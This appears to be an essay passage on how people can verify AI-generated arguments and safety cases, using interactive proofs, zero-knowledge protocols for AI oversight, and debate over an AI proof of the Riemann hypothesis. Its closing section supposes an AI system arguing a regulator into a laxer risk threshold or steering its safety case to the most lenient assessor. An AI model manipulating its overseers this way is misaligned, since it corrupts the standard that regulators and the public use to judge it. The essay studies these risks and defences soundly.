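Audiences that can't check everything often agree in advance on who will check what. A mathematics department that can't follow a specialist proof accepts it because a journal's referees did. A regulator could similarly require an AI company to use an independent assessor, keep a complete log of experiments, and commit to a list of tests before training.

Safety engineers have worked this way for decades. The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 asks for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that gives a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An argument can meet some of these criteria and not others. The hospital report was compelling and comprehensible but not valid, and a safety case consisting of 17 million lines of Lean might be valid without being comprehensible. Because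 the case must name the use and the environment, a company that has made one for a text-only model can't reuse it for a model that runs code on the company's servers.

But people can follow a procedure and still approve a bad case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. This happened partly because people widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

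If the hospital committee has endorsed a procedure in which members read a report once and then vote, the flattering report still passes. An audience's endorsement shows only that the audience approves of the procedure. The regulator also needs to know how often the procedure accepts a bad case.

### Putting numbers on the person who checks

The interactive-proof analysis by Zhang and colleagues makes this exact for some tasks. Its guarantee depends on the check and on the person doing it. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. To be sure of catching a false claim, the person has to do the check correctly and the check has to expose the error. The chance that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most:

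1 − c × (1 − q)

For n checks, the limit is this number raised to the power n. A true claim must also pass every check. If an honest AI system gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

One of their examples is a claim that matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The person can check this without redoing the multiplication. He tosses a coin for each column of C to decide whether to include it, then adds up the included columns. Next he adds up the same columns of B, multiplies A by the sum, and compares the two results. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible sequences of tosses reveal the error, so q is 1/2.

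Suppose a careful person does 99% of these checks correctly and the AI system gives adequate answers 99% of the time. The limit for a single check is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%:

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

If the audience wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, a careful person must do exactly five checks. A careless person who does 90% of the checks correctly would need six to get below 5%, and the formula would then guarantee only that he accepts at least 50% of true claims. No number of checks meets both targets for him. The claim, the checks and the AI system are the same for both people, but only the careful one has a certified way to check the claim.

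A method that is perfect in theory can also do worse than a rough one if the person using it makes mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the example, the tables have 20 rows and 20 columns. Multiplying A by B directly would expose any error if the person did it perfectly, but the paper assumes that he gets such a long calculation right only 93.8% of the time, so he might accept up to 6.2% of false claims. Five of the smaller checks reduce that limit to 3.3%. This result depends on the assumed figures, and direct multiplication would meet both targets if it were somewhat easier to do.

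Small checks don't always help. Suppose the organiser with the conference schedule has 100 requirements and does 90% of his random checks correctly. He would need 332 passed checks to make the chance of accepting a false claim at most 5%, and with that many checks he would almost certainly fail a correct schedule by mistake. He would do better to go through the whole list once, carefully.

Nobody has measured c for real reviewers. An average from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee has to hold whatever the AI system writes, including accurate answers that it explains confusingly. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations without people, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and the smaller Haiku 4.5 challenged the answers and decided whether to accept them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without revision,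 and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The guarantee didn't apply to these simulations, because Haiku made up its own challenges instead of running fixed checks. But Haiku's worse judgment on the harder questions fits Toulmin's view that an audience can be competent in one field and not in another.

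### Convinced without understanding

The person who checks the matrices learns that C is right but nothing about where the numbers came from. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff took this idea further with the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

Suppose Alice says she can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and Bob doubts it. While Bob looks away, she colours the map and covers every country with a card. Bob picks a border at random and lifts the cards on either side of it. If the colours differ, Alice swaps the three colours around at random and covers the map again, and Bob picks another border. If the map has ten borders and no such colouring exists, Bob has at least a 10% chance of catching her in each round, so her chance of getting through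 44 rounds uncaught is less than 1%.

All Bob ever sees is two different colours in a random order, which he could have made up himself. He ends up nearly certain that the colouring exists, and no better at colouring the map. He also can't pass his certainty on. If he shows a friend a video, the friend may suspect that Alice and Bob agreed on the borders beforehand, so this proof isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense. (Cryptographers have since invented versions that anyone can check.)

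Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a protocol of this kind exists for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is whether a statement has a Lean proof of a given length. So in principle, Alpöge could have convinced everybody that he had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without showing any of it.

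This could be useful to a company that wants to satisfy a regulator without handing over its model. But Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that it can't work in general when the answer depends on an outside judgement or experiment. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing his medical records, but the answer depends on a doctor's opinion of those records. In another, a business partner wants evidence that a new drug works, but a sample for testing would reveal the drug's secret structure.

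In a simplified version of the drug example, a table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test. A company claims to know a molecule that passes all the tests. A cheat could pick any molecule, invent perfect results for it, and then behave exactly as an honest company would. The partner can detect the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule. Any method that reliably catches cheats must therefore often lead the partner to ask about an honest company's molecule too, and so learn which molecule it is.

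The proof holds even if the partner has much more time than the original work took. It also covers debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the partner still can't reliably catch cheats without learning the secret. However, the proof assumes test results are random, so a molecule's structure gives no clue to them. It shows that no method works for every such problem, but particular problems may still have one.

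Chiesa and colleagues also found a solution to the difficulty. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine results that support its claim. Similarly, an independent testing body could sign the results of tests on the company's model. The regulator would have to trust that body to sign only real results. The agreed check would also have to specify the tests in advance. Otherwise, the company could prove it has five signed passes without disclosing fifteen signed failures.

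### Whether understanding is part of validity

Bob has good reason to believe Alice, but he still doesn't know how to colour the map. Mathematicians were in a similar position in 2026, and they disagreed about whether that was good enough.

HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews, recorded before Alpöge's announcement, about how mathematicians would react if an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with a proof no human could understand. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said a proof that nobody could read would not be a proof for him. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thought such a proof would be a great achievement if several separate kernels accepted it, even if nobody understood it at first. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished badly explained proofs from proofs too complex to read in a lifetime. He thought the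 second kind would make people surer of something they already believed but would change little else for mathematicians.

Reactions to the real proof were similarly divided. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who doesn't think the proof is mathematics and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

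Many of these complaints are compatible with the theorem being true. James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, but still said mathematicians had really wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported the same attitude toward OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said mathematicians seemed to agree it was correct because the Lean code compiled, but that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands.

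The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of these problems, has to turn such opinions into a decision. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, survive at least two years of rigorous examination, and win "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute may judge acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise the solution. If it then decides to consider the solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.

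The rules combine actual acceptance with an agreed procedure, and the two years give competent people time for something like full scrutiny. The rules don't mention understanding, so the institute could pay under them even if mathematicians came to accept a proof only because it passed Lean's check. But suitable publications normally have experts review and verify each paper, and it is hard to imagine anyone refereeing 17 million lines. The institute can relax that condition if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also warned of a long and difficult journey to "real understanding".

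It seems better to keep understanding and validity apart when the only question is whether a theorem is true. Maynard can be sure of the answer and still want the explanation, and calling the proof invalid would hide the fact that he has the answer. Understanding matters because someone who knows why a theorem is true can use the idea elsewhere, or notice when it stops applying.

A regulator needs some of that understanding to do its job. If the company gives the successor access to its servers a month after approval, someone at the regulator has to realise that the safety case assumed the successor had no such access. The regulator's engineers don't have to follow every line of the derivation, but they do need to understand what the case concludes, what it assumes and when it no longer holds. That is a sensible reading of "comprehensible" in the defence standard.

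Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, suggest a compromise in which each reader states how much effort they can put in and how much loss of meaning they will tolerate. A proof would be acceptable if every reader could check some version of it within those limits. A person might read a summary of the main argument while machines check billions of small steps. Yu and Jia admit that there is no agreed measure of lost meaning, and that some proofs may have no version that people can understand. A summary can leave out a flaw in the full proof, so a reader who checks only the summary still depends on whoever checked the rest.

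### Whether this is only persuasion

The objection that audience-dependent validity is just persuasion holds only for the standard of actual acceptance, under which a sufficiently persuasive system could make anything valid. The other standards depend on who the audience is, but not on its opinion. In the same way, whether peanuts are safe to eat depends on who is eating them, but persuading someone with an allergy that they are safe doesn't make them safe.

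In the matrix example, the guarantee depends on how reliably the person carries out the checks, not on how he feels about the claim. Flattery can make a report more convincing without making it easier to check. Karnatak and colleagues point out that even a correct verdict can have a bad basis. One user may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another may accept it because the system's presentation encouraged him to defer.

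The objection is harder to answer when the right verdict depends partly on what the audience chooses. The regulator can be wrong about how likely the successor is to do serious harm, because that is a question of fact. But the regulator and the public partly decide whether a risk of one in 10,000 is acceptable, and no calculation can settle that question for them. If an AI system argued them into accepting one in 100, it would have changed the standard that its own case has to meet. It could do something similar by choosing its audience, for example by sending the case to the assessor most likely to approve it. The regulator can guard against both by setting the acceptable risk and appointing the assessors before it sees the case.
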